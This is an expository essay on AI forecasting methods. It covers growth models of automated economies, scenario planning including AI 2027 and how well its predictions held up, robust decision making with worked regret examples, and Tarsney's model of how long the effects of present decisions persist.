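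A claim that a machine is possible can be true even if nobody has built the machine. Tsiolkovsky was right that a rocket could reach space, though nobody had sent one there by 1930. Such a claim fails if somebody finds an error in the calculation, or if an experiment shows that a necessary part can't work, though a defender can then suggest a different part. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Exploratory engineering* warns that designers must take care not to slip into pseudoscience, because nobody can yet test their designs by experiment. Critics dismiss exploratory engineering as armchair speculation.

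A designer can make these claims easier to test by listing the parts the machine needs, saying which ones engineers could try soon, and stating beforehand what result would count against the design. The 2026 experiments would now be strong evidence against sceptics if they had agreed in 1992 that placing carbon fragments was the hard part, but weak evidence if they had said the hard part was doing it billions of times without error.

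A design can support three distinct claims: that physics permits the machine, that engineers have a way to build it starting from present tools, and that the result is worth the cost. The space settlements that the physicist Gerard O'Neill planned in the 1970s arguably pass the first test, but they also depended on a lunar outpost, better superconductors, optimistic cost projections from NASA and public support. The success rate of exploratory engineering depends on which claim is tested, because few of its designs have violated physics but few have led to a machine that went on sale.

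In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson wrote that little in Drexler's *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but that its method gave little indication of how soon the technology would arrive. He guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. Drexler wrote as if nanotechnology would come suddenly, and Hanson found no argument for this beyond the fact that people with full nanotechnology could do many things quickly. He pointed out that jet planes can circle the world in a day, but that this didn't mean the first country with any industry could take over the world.

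A reader replied that one or two centuries sounded right if humans did the research, but that advanced AI could speed it up. Denain and Ho want people to work on this sort of disagreement, which would require going through Drexler's intermediate steps and identifying which are slow because of a lack of ideas and which because of laboratory work.

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke had a much easier job than Drexler, because each relied on one or two well-tested laws and a few measured quantities. Drexler's molecular factory needs many reactions to work together, and he could be wrong about any of them. The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* argues that long-range projections should start from what mature physics and chemistry allow, since social theories are much more likely to change. That is good advice for setting limits, but it helps less with complicated designs, because a designer can get every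 law right and still overlook an interaction between parts.

### An economy that can build its own workers

Economists study similar conditional questions about the whole economy. They often call growth *explosive* if it is about ten times as fast as in today's richest economies, as a guest on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) explained. A common threshold is 30% a year, at which world output would double every 2.6 years.

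A standard model of production is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. A typical value for α is one-third. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital raises output by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%, because there are too few people to use the extra machines. This is why countries can't get rich simply by investing more and more.

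Now suppose that a machine can do everything a worker does. L then becomes something people can build. If they double both the ordinary capital and the robots, output doubles too, so output is proportional to the total stock of machines. Let a be the yearly output from each dollar of that stock, s the share of output that people reinvest and δ the share of the stock that wears out each year. The growth rate is

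g = s × a − δ

To get a number for a, suppose that a worker today uses $300,000 of capital and produces $100,000 a year, and that α is one-third. In this model, the most productive way to spend a million dollars is to put a third into ordinary capital and two-thirds into robots. The table shows the resulting growth if 10% of the stock wears out every year.

| Cost of replacing one worker | Yearly output per dollar (a) | Growth if people reinvest 25% | Growth if people reinvest 50% |
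|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.18 | −6% | −1% |
| $30,000 | 0.82 | 10% | 31% |
| $7,500 | 2.06 | 42% | 93% |

The last row is for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does the work of four people. The first row is negative because machines at that price would wear out faster than they could replace themselves, so people would keep relying on human workers. In the model, growth easily exceeds 30% if robots and their chips are cheap, but doesn't reach it if they are expensive. The model includes no new inventions after the robots.

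*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar result from detailed data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, most recently for 2017. With data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, one can calculate the highest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. An earlier part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this method, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out. With free robot workers, output would double roughly every year. Including the cost of robots and chips changes this little, even if that cost were ten times as high.

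Cost has less effect in Binder's analysis than in the simple model because Binder assumes today's production methods, with about as many workers per factory as now. In the simple model, people use far more robots when they are cheap. Neither assumption is quite realistic, but Binder's is more cautious.

Time spent on construction lowers the growth rate. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates delays industry by industry and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year under wartime-style use of factories, which still means doubling in about a year. Reinvesting only half of output would increase the doubling time to 20 months. Growth would also be slower in the first few years, since today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

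These tables have had some success in prediction. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed them, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. But the economy of 1950 had human workers and resembled the economy he had measured much more than an automated one would.

Growth could speed up further if machines also produce ideas. Doubling all the workers and machines should double output, since people could copy every factory. But as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, it would also double the resources for research, and any number of factories can use the same idea at once, so output would more than double. If the first doubling of output took two years and each doubling made the next one 10% faster, they would take 2, 1.82, 1.65 years and so on, which adds up to 22 years for infinitely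 many doublings. As with AI that speeds up its own research, growth would have to slow before then.

The economists Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. This is a problem for arguments that automated AI research would lead directly to spacecraft and nanotechnology, because AIs that can do research but not physical work might have many designs and too few machines to build them.

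### Bottlenecks

The most common objection to these models is that machines won't be able to do everything. Suppose humans must still do one in 20 tasks, and every product requires all the tasks. Binder answers that workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones, which would let output grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

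The answer depends heavily on the fraction of tasks that humans must still do. If it is one in five, output can grow only fivefold, which takes just over two years. The answer also assumes that people can move into the remaining jobs, but former accountants could not all become surgeons or nuclear inspectors in four years. On the other hand, Binder's economy consists mainly of mines, factories and power stations, so jobs like babysitting, which people may always want a human to do, can't limit its growth.

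Natural resources seem a weaker objection. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Oil is the exception, and Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. One reply was that companies can already make oil from coal or gas, though they would have to do so on a much larger scale. Readers of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also disputed whether four hours of battery storage would make solar power reliable. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, Binder's doubling time gets closer to two years.

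One speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a discussion that included Trammell, argued that adding people to a research project has limited benefits because human brains communicate slowly and each person has only a faint idea of what the others are doing. AIs that share information faster could relieve this bottleneck, but they would still have to wait for physical processes, such as a furnace heating up or a cell culture growing.

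Governments might also forbid an automated economy. Binder thinks that stopping one would be very hard, since any country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. This may be true, but it is a political forecast, and the industry tables provide no evidence for it. Countries have refused profitable technologies before, and people who expected to lose their jobs would have a strong reason to refuse this one.

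Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine such objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive and thought explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. But they concluded that high confidence was unwarranted, because nobody knew how strict regulators would be, how tight the physical bottlenecks were or how fast automation would spread. Three years later, Binder has made the physical bottlenecks look looser, but it is still just as uncertain how strict regulators would be.

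Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a slower start, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and nanotechnology comes last. It estimates that the first stage could raise output tenfold within a few years and that robots could then double about once a year, which agrees with Binder's figure. Forethought also expects nanoscale robots that eventually double in days or weeks, based on experience curves and comparisons with living things. That estimate deserves less trust, for the reason Denain and Ho gave about fruit flies. Binder points out that algae can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry power over long distances. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still incur most of the costs in Binder's design, so its energy supply would still take weeks to double.

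### Output and particular technologies

Even a reliable forecast of economic growth would not show which technologies will exist. Binder's economy doubles every year using the production methods of 2017, so it could grow a thousandfold in ten years and still contain only things that an engineer of 2017 would recognise, apart from the robots and the AIs. A world with a hundred times the total output might have sent probes to the stars or built a great many houses.

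Conversely, a small laboratory that developed an extremely dangerous virus would add almost nothing to national output, so people deciding how to guard against such a virus would learn little from a growth forecast.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, can also understate growth in production, because statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose machines double the production of goods every year, but goods become so cheap that people spend only 5% of their money on them. The other 95% goes to services that people still want from humans, such as live music and personal care, and these don't grow at all. Measured growth is then only about 5% a year (0.05 × 100%). Denain and Ho quote a remark that real GDP growth could even fall during full automation. For this reason, Binder measures physical output instead.

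In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) instead measure progress in years of research, and argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. This measure is more relevant to questions about nanotechnology, but it still requires an estimate of how long nanotechnology would take at the current pace of research. If Hanson's guess of one to three centuries is right, research would take 10 to 30 years at ten times the current pace, and one to three years at a hundred times. Cotra's expectation of a year or two after the arrival of superhuman AI therefore requires roughly a hundredfold speedup, with laboratory work speeding up as much as thinking.

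## Scenarios and planning without agreed probabilities

Engineers and economists who study AI usually ask one question at a time, such as how fast machines could build more machines, and hold most other things fixed. A government has to prepare for many things at once, including what AI can do, who controls it, how rivals react and what voters will accept. A *scenario* combines assumptions about such things into a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go. Some writers assign probabilities to their scenarios, and others deliberately don't.

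### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into strategic planning at RAND in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had no past cases to study. He worked out step by step how such a war might start, spread and end, and looked for points where a decision could change the outcome. In *The Year 2000*, he and Wiener applied the method to whole societies. They described a "standard world" that continued existing trends without surprises, then varied it by making it more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered.

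The oil company Shell made the method famous. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work in the early 1970s, recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that the first attempts were of little use because they only listed uncertainties managers already knew about. His team then tried to separate what was bound to happen from what was still open. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges is certain to cause a flood downstream within days. Similarly, demand for oil was rising, and some exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they would soon have reason to pump less and charge more. Shell's managers had worked through such a scenario before the price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

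The story is weaker evidence for scenarios than people often suppose. Wack was describing his own success, nobody knows how Shell would have done without him, and planners whose scenarios missed the next crisis have less reason to write about their work. The useful part was also a prediction, since Wack's team thought an oil price rise was coming and gave reasons.

### Five AI futures with ten endings

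The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote scenarios about AI between August 2024 and April 2025, partly modelled on Shell's 2025 energy scenarios. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change important decisions. They cut these to nine that were as independent of each other as possible, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to restrict the most powerful models.

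The staff treated each of the nine factors as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. They then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, they dropped every case in which the United States and China begin an all-out AI race even though AI has not sped up research. The four rules they describe would alone leave 210 combinations. The staff grouped what remained into about ten stories, which 20 outside experts then criticised. The first draft of the arms race story ended in open conflict, but some experts expected a long, cautious rivalry, so the final version has both endings.

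The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one developer or several dominate. In "Plateau", data and investment run short and progress stalls by late 2026. In reality, AI had by then solved the Navier-Stokes problem and was speeding up AI research, so at least the timing of that scenario is wrong. The scenarios are meant to let officials test a policy against several futures, so this error doesn't refute the set.

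The staff considered giving the scenarios probabilities and decided not to, because they wanted officials to take each one seriously. But one of their main findings is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a judgment of probability.

### One best guess

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project instead tried to be right, so they wrote down their best guess. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then about what would probably follow, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies. They later added a second, more hopeful ending.

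A best guess can still be very improbable. A reader's scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), counts 53 predictions in the AI 2027 scenario. If each had an independent 90% chance of coming true, about 48 would come true on average, but the chance of all 53 coming true would be only 0.4%. The scenario's dates were also on the early side. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it be read as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had only about a 20% chance of moving faster.

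In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo gave several reasons for writing a scenario as a whole story. Someone who has to fill in every step may find that an outcome she dismissed makes sense, or that one she expected has holes she cannot fix. People who argue about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" can compare their stories to find out whether they disagree. Writers also run into questions nobody has asked. Kokotajlo began thinking about how chatbots would come to describe themselves and their place in the world only when he reached that part of an earlier scenario.

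A set of ten scenarios is much harder to evaluate afterward than a single best guess, because the more futures it covers, the less it means that one of them turned out roughly right. A set is useful if it makes officials prepare for something they would otherwise have ignored, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

### How the 2021 and 2025 scenarios have done

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a reader graded the scenario's predictions for the first three years.

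| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The story's accuracy is impressive given that Kokotajlo did not expect every part of it to come true. He wrote that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so, and that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader scored Kokotajlo well above Asimov on the scale Arb Research had used, but Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

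The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader thought the prediction that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024 was among the furthest off, but a reader replied that it was "completely on the money".

Kokotajlo went through the whole scenario with Collier in 2026. The scenario correctly described chatbots that would learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then become agents that work on their own. But Kokotajlo had expected companies to train these agents on games such as Diplomacy, and companies mostly used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He also expected many new chip factories by 2024, a flood of AI propaganda, and an internet split between political and religious groups. None of this happened as described.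 Kokotajlo thinks propaganda may be as common as predicted without anyone having noticed, but if that is possible, the prediction was too vague to score.

Grading *AI 2027* raises the same difficulty in a more technical form. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared actual progress with predicted progress and estimated that it was moving at 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted rise. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had predicted.

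The 65% depends on how they averaged such results. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew nearly as fast as predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the predicted pace according to the graph they originally published, or 104% according to what their model implied once they had corrected an error in the graph. The 66% is the better measure of how good their published forecasts were.

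In April 2026 the *AI 2027 Tracker* marked 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if we count all 53, 61% if we leave out those not yet testable, and 87% if we also leave out those still emerging.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to correct their dates. In the scenario, AI takes a year to go from automating all coding to superintelligence, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32, so this period would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. This is a sensible use of a detailed scenario, but it assumes that the pace stays constant, and the group's dates have since moved earlier.

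### Technical and political predictions

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, December 2026) argues that the technical predictions in both scenarios held up and most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo's examples of failed predictions include AI propaganda and a divided internet in the first scenario, and the centralisation of China's AI companies in the second. Nardo thinks this record will matter less from now on because AI's future will increasingly depend on politics, and extrapolating trends can't show whether the United States and China will negotiate.

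Nardo gives examples rather than a count, and some cases don't fit the pattern. The mistake about chip factories was technical or economic. Kokotajlo also foresaw a political event, the United States restricting China's access to chips, although it happened two years earlier than in the story. The pattern is still plausible because it fits older evidence. Tetlock's specialists could forecast which countries would build nuclear weapons but had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where the causes are less well understood.

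A third long forecast gives some support. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the 2024 essay it grades, found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The essay wrongly predicted that freely available AI models would fall behind and fade away. This prediction was about technology and business, but the essay's argument about competition between countries partly relied on it, so a technical mistake can also undermine a political forecast.

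Nardo also observes that forecasts are getting less precise. The 2021 scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote alone, described a single future five years ahead. A whole team spent months on *AI 2027* and looked only about two years ahead, but gave two endings and wide ranges of dates. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. Another possible explanation is that the team was more open about its uncertainty, which would be an improvement.

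### When detail makes a future seem more likely

Adding details to a story makes it less likely to be true but often makes it seem more likely. For his 2005 book, Tetlock tested this by asking experts about the possible break-up of Canada. They first judged it as a single possibility, then considered increasingly specific versions. In one, Quebec secedes, the eastern provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. According to an Econlib summary (2006), imagining these futures led people to give higher probabilities to events that didn't happen.

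The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the subject. Foxes are Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, while "hedgehogs" explain most things by one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they could vividly imagine each path to a break-up, whereas hedgehogs dismissed the strange ones. CXO Advisory, summarising the book, warns that open-minded people can give the alternatives probabilities that add up to more than one.

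An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of surviving. She then considers four separate ways it could break up and judges each to be 10% likely. Her estimates for a break-up now add up to 40%, and if she leaves survival at 80%, the total is 120%. She can divide everything by 1.2 to bring the total back to 100%, but a break-up then has a 33% chance. She has raised her original estimate by two-thirds without learning anything new about Canada.

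Canada's staying together doesn't prove that the lower estimates were right, but estimates that add up to more than 100% are wrong whatever happens. Unpacking can also correct an error if the expert had forgotten a real danger. She can test for this by unpacking survival in the same detail, for instance by listing the ways Quebec's voters might decide to stay, and seeing whether her estimate moves back.

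Giving readers ten vivid endings with no probabilities attached creates a serious problem, because the chances they privately assign can add up to more than 100%. A reader who gives each ending a 15% chance has assigned 150% in total, and nobody will notice because nobody asked for numbers. Tetlock and colleagues trained forecasters to think of more futures while checking that their probabilities for competing outcomes did not exceed 100%. Scenario writers could ask their readers to do the same.

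### Robust decision making

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can still compare plans. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND (2003), describes a way to do this that became known as *robust decision making*. Analysts start with the plans and look for futures in which each would fail, rather than settling the probabilities first and then looking for the best plan.

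1. Planners list the available plans, the facts they are unsure about and the results they care about. They also choose one or more models that connect these.
2. A computer runs every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. For each combination, the analysts calculate each plan's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. They pick a plan whose regret is low in most futures and find out what the futures where it does badly have in common.
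5. They change the plan to deal with those futures, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it. Then they run the models again.
6. When they can't improve the plan any further, they tell the decision-makers which futures still defeat it, and how likely those would have to be to justify a different choice.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes tested policies on economic growth and pollution across many possible futures for the twenty-first century. Fixed policies did badly in many of them. A policy that set targets but relaxed them if they became too expensive did better.

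A made-up example illustrates the third step. Suppose a government must decide how to prepare for AI that can do most human work. It can act now, wait, or follow a staged plan that starts with cheap measures and expands them if progress is fast. This AI may arrive quickly or slowly. The payoffs are scores out of 100.

| Plan | Payoff if fast | Payoff if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
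|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 80 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Staged plan | 65 | 75 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The best payoff in the fast future is 80, so waiting, which scores 10, has a regret of 70. The best payoff in the slow future is 90, so acting now has a regret of 40. The staged plan is never the best choice, but its regret is at most 15. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should choose the staged plan, and it doesn't need any probabilities to do so.

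The last step is to check how much the choice depends on the probabilities. If p is the chance of a fast arrival, the average payoffs are 50 + 30p for acting now, 90 − 80p for waiting and 75 − 10p for the staged plan. The staged plan has the highest average whenever p is between about 21% and 62%. Two ministers who put the chance at 25% and 60% can therefore adopt the same plan without settling their disagreement.

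A drawback of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret is that the choice can depend on a plan nobody adopts. Suppose somebody suggests a crash programme that scores 120 in the fast future and 0 in the slow one. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But it raises the best possible score in the fast future to 120, which increases the staged plan's largest regret to 55, while that of acting now stays at 40. The government should then switch to acting now, although it has learned nothing about the plans it was already considering. This is less damaging for Lempert and colleagues, who use regret to find weaknesses in a plan rather than as an automatic rule.

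### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise officials to use AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a particular date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to add AI scenarios to their contingency plans, including some in which AGI arrives soon.

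Some measures are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. Others, such as strict safety rules that assume AGI is near, make sense only on a particular timeline. Preparing too early also has costs, such as rules that small companies can't afford to follow and research that nobody does as a result. These costs are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made.

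Different policies should also respond to different evidence. Security agencies should react when a laboratory demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Labour ministries can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but they need to set up unemployment insurance and retraining beforehand because that takes years.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should each lead officials to revise any plan that assumes a late arrival. One is AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger may already have been met, depending on how one reads it. Multiplying METR's early-2026 time horizon of about 12 hours by Redwood Research's factor of 20 for easily checked software tasks gives 240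 hours, or six working weeks, but only for those tasks and at a 50% success rate.

Because of such ambiguities, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They note that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. But the same history could also be a reason to use trip wires. If officials find a reason to discount each milestone when it arrives, a commitment made beforehand may be the only thing that gets them to act. A reasonable compromise would be to commit to a formal review by a fixed deadline, but not to its result.

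A trigger also has to come early enough to act on. If a new agency takes three years to set up and the warning comes one year before AGI, the staged plan is hardly better than waiting, and its payoff of 65 in the fast future is too high. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

### Choosing the scenarios

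One objection to robust decision making is that choosing the scenarios brings back the probabilities it seems to avoid. The invented case could include a third future, in which AI arrives so fast that a staged plan can't keep up. In that future, acting now would score 70, waiting 0 and the staged plan 20. The staged plan's largest regret would rise from 15 to 50, and acting now would become the best choice, with a largest regret of 40. Whoever decides whether to include this future therefore decides what the government should do. Leaving it out treats it as impossible, while including it gives it as much influence as the others, even if its chance is one in a million.

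The difficulty remains even with thousands of computer runs. If analysts prefer the plan that does well in the largest share of runs, they are in effect treating every run as equally likely. They could make a plan look better just by running more versions of the futures that suit it.

The Centre for Future Generations' set of scenarios shows how easily this happens. The Centre's staff dropped the combination in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no treaty exists. They thought the first two conditions could not both be true, but they would be if a Chinese company were more than a year ahead of everyone else. That future may be unlikely, but it is possible, and European officials might want to think about it. The Centre acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, and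 it had outside experts look for gaps.

The objection is correct, but the method is still useful because deciding whether to include a future doesn't require an exact probability. People who give it a 5% chance and a 30% chance can agree that it belongs in the table. The analysts can then calculate how likely it must be to change the choice. Suppose that the original fast and slow futures are equally likely and the very fast one has a chance of q. Acting now scores 65 + 5q on average and the staged plan scores 70 − 50q, so acting now is better if q is above about 9%. The government still has to judge whether the chance of the very fast future is above or below that threshold, but researchers may be able to agree on that even if they can't agree on an exact probability.

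### How long the effects of a decision last

All these plans assume that a decision made now will still matter in the far future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examined this assumption in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermists hold that we should often choose what to do mainly by its effects on the far future. Critics object that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney modeled this objection by giving an action's effects some chance of disappearing each year.

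Suppose an action raises the chance that the world is in a good state, such as one where humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence. Later events can cancel the difference. Another disaster could destroy humanity anyway, or the world could reach the good state without the action, for instance because another government would have passed the same safety law ten years later. If such events happen at a constant rate r, the chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

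If the action raises the chance of the good state by p, and that state is worth v more each year than the alternative, the expected value of the action is

p × v × ∫ e⁻ʳᵗ dt = p × v / r

where the integral runs over all future years. With r at 1% a year, the effect is worth as much as one that lasts for exactly 100 years. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions, so that its value grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ is 6/r⁴, which makes the answer far more sensitive to r.

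| Yearly rate r | Time until half the effect is gone | Value if the civilisation stays the same size | Value if it keeps spreading, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 100 years' worth | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1,000 years' worth | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 10,000 years' worth | 100,000,000 |

Nobody knows r, and low values have enormous influence when we average over the possibilities. Suppose r has a 99% chance of being 1% and a 1% chance of being 0.01%. For a spreading civilisation, more than 99.999% of the expected value comes from the lower value of r. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is fairly robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who refuses to base decisions on such probabilities can therefore accept the model but reject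 the case for longtermism.

The model is also useful for deciding which research about the far future is worth doing. A government needs to know whether something it can change now will still make a difference in the year 3000, but not what people will be doing then. If r is 1%, less than 0.01% of the effect remains after a thousand years, so a detailed scenario of the year 3000 would barely help a government decide what to do today. Research on the next few decades would still be valuable, because about three-quarters of the effect remains after 30 years.

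Learning more about r may be more useful than any scenario. Historians can study how long constitutions, empires and religions have lasted, although survivorship bias could distort this evidence too. The model's largest simplification is that r stays constant. Advanced AI might raise r by making the world change faster, or lower it by helping a government stay in power and enforce the same rules for centuries. If AI lowered r, decisions made around the arrival of AGI would matter for much longer than past decisions have. Researchers can already study whether machines could enforce rules for that long.
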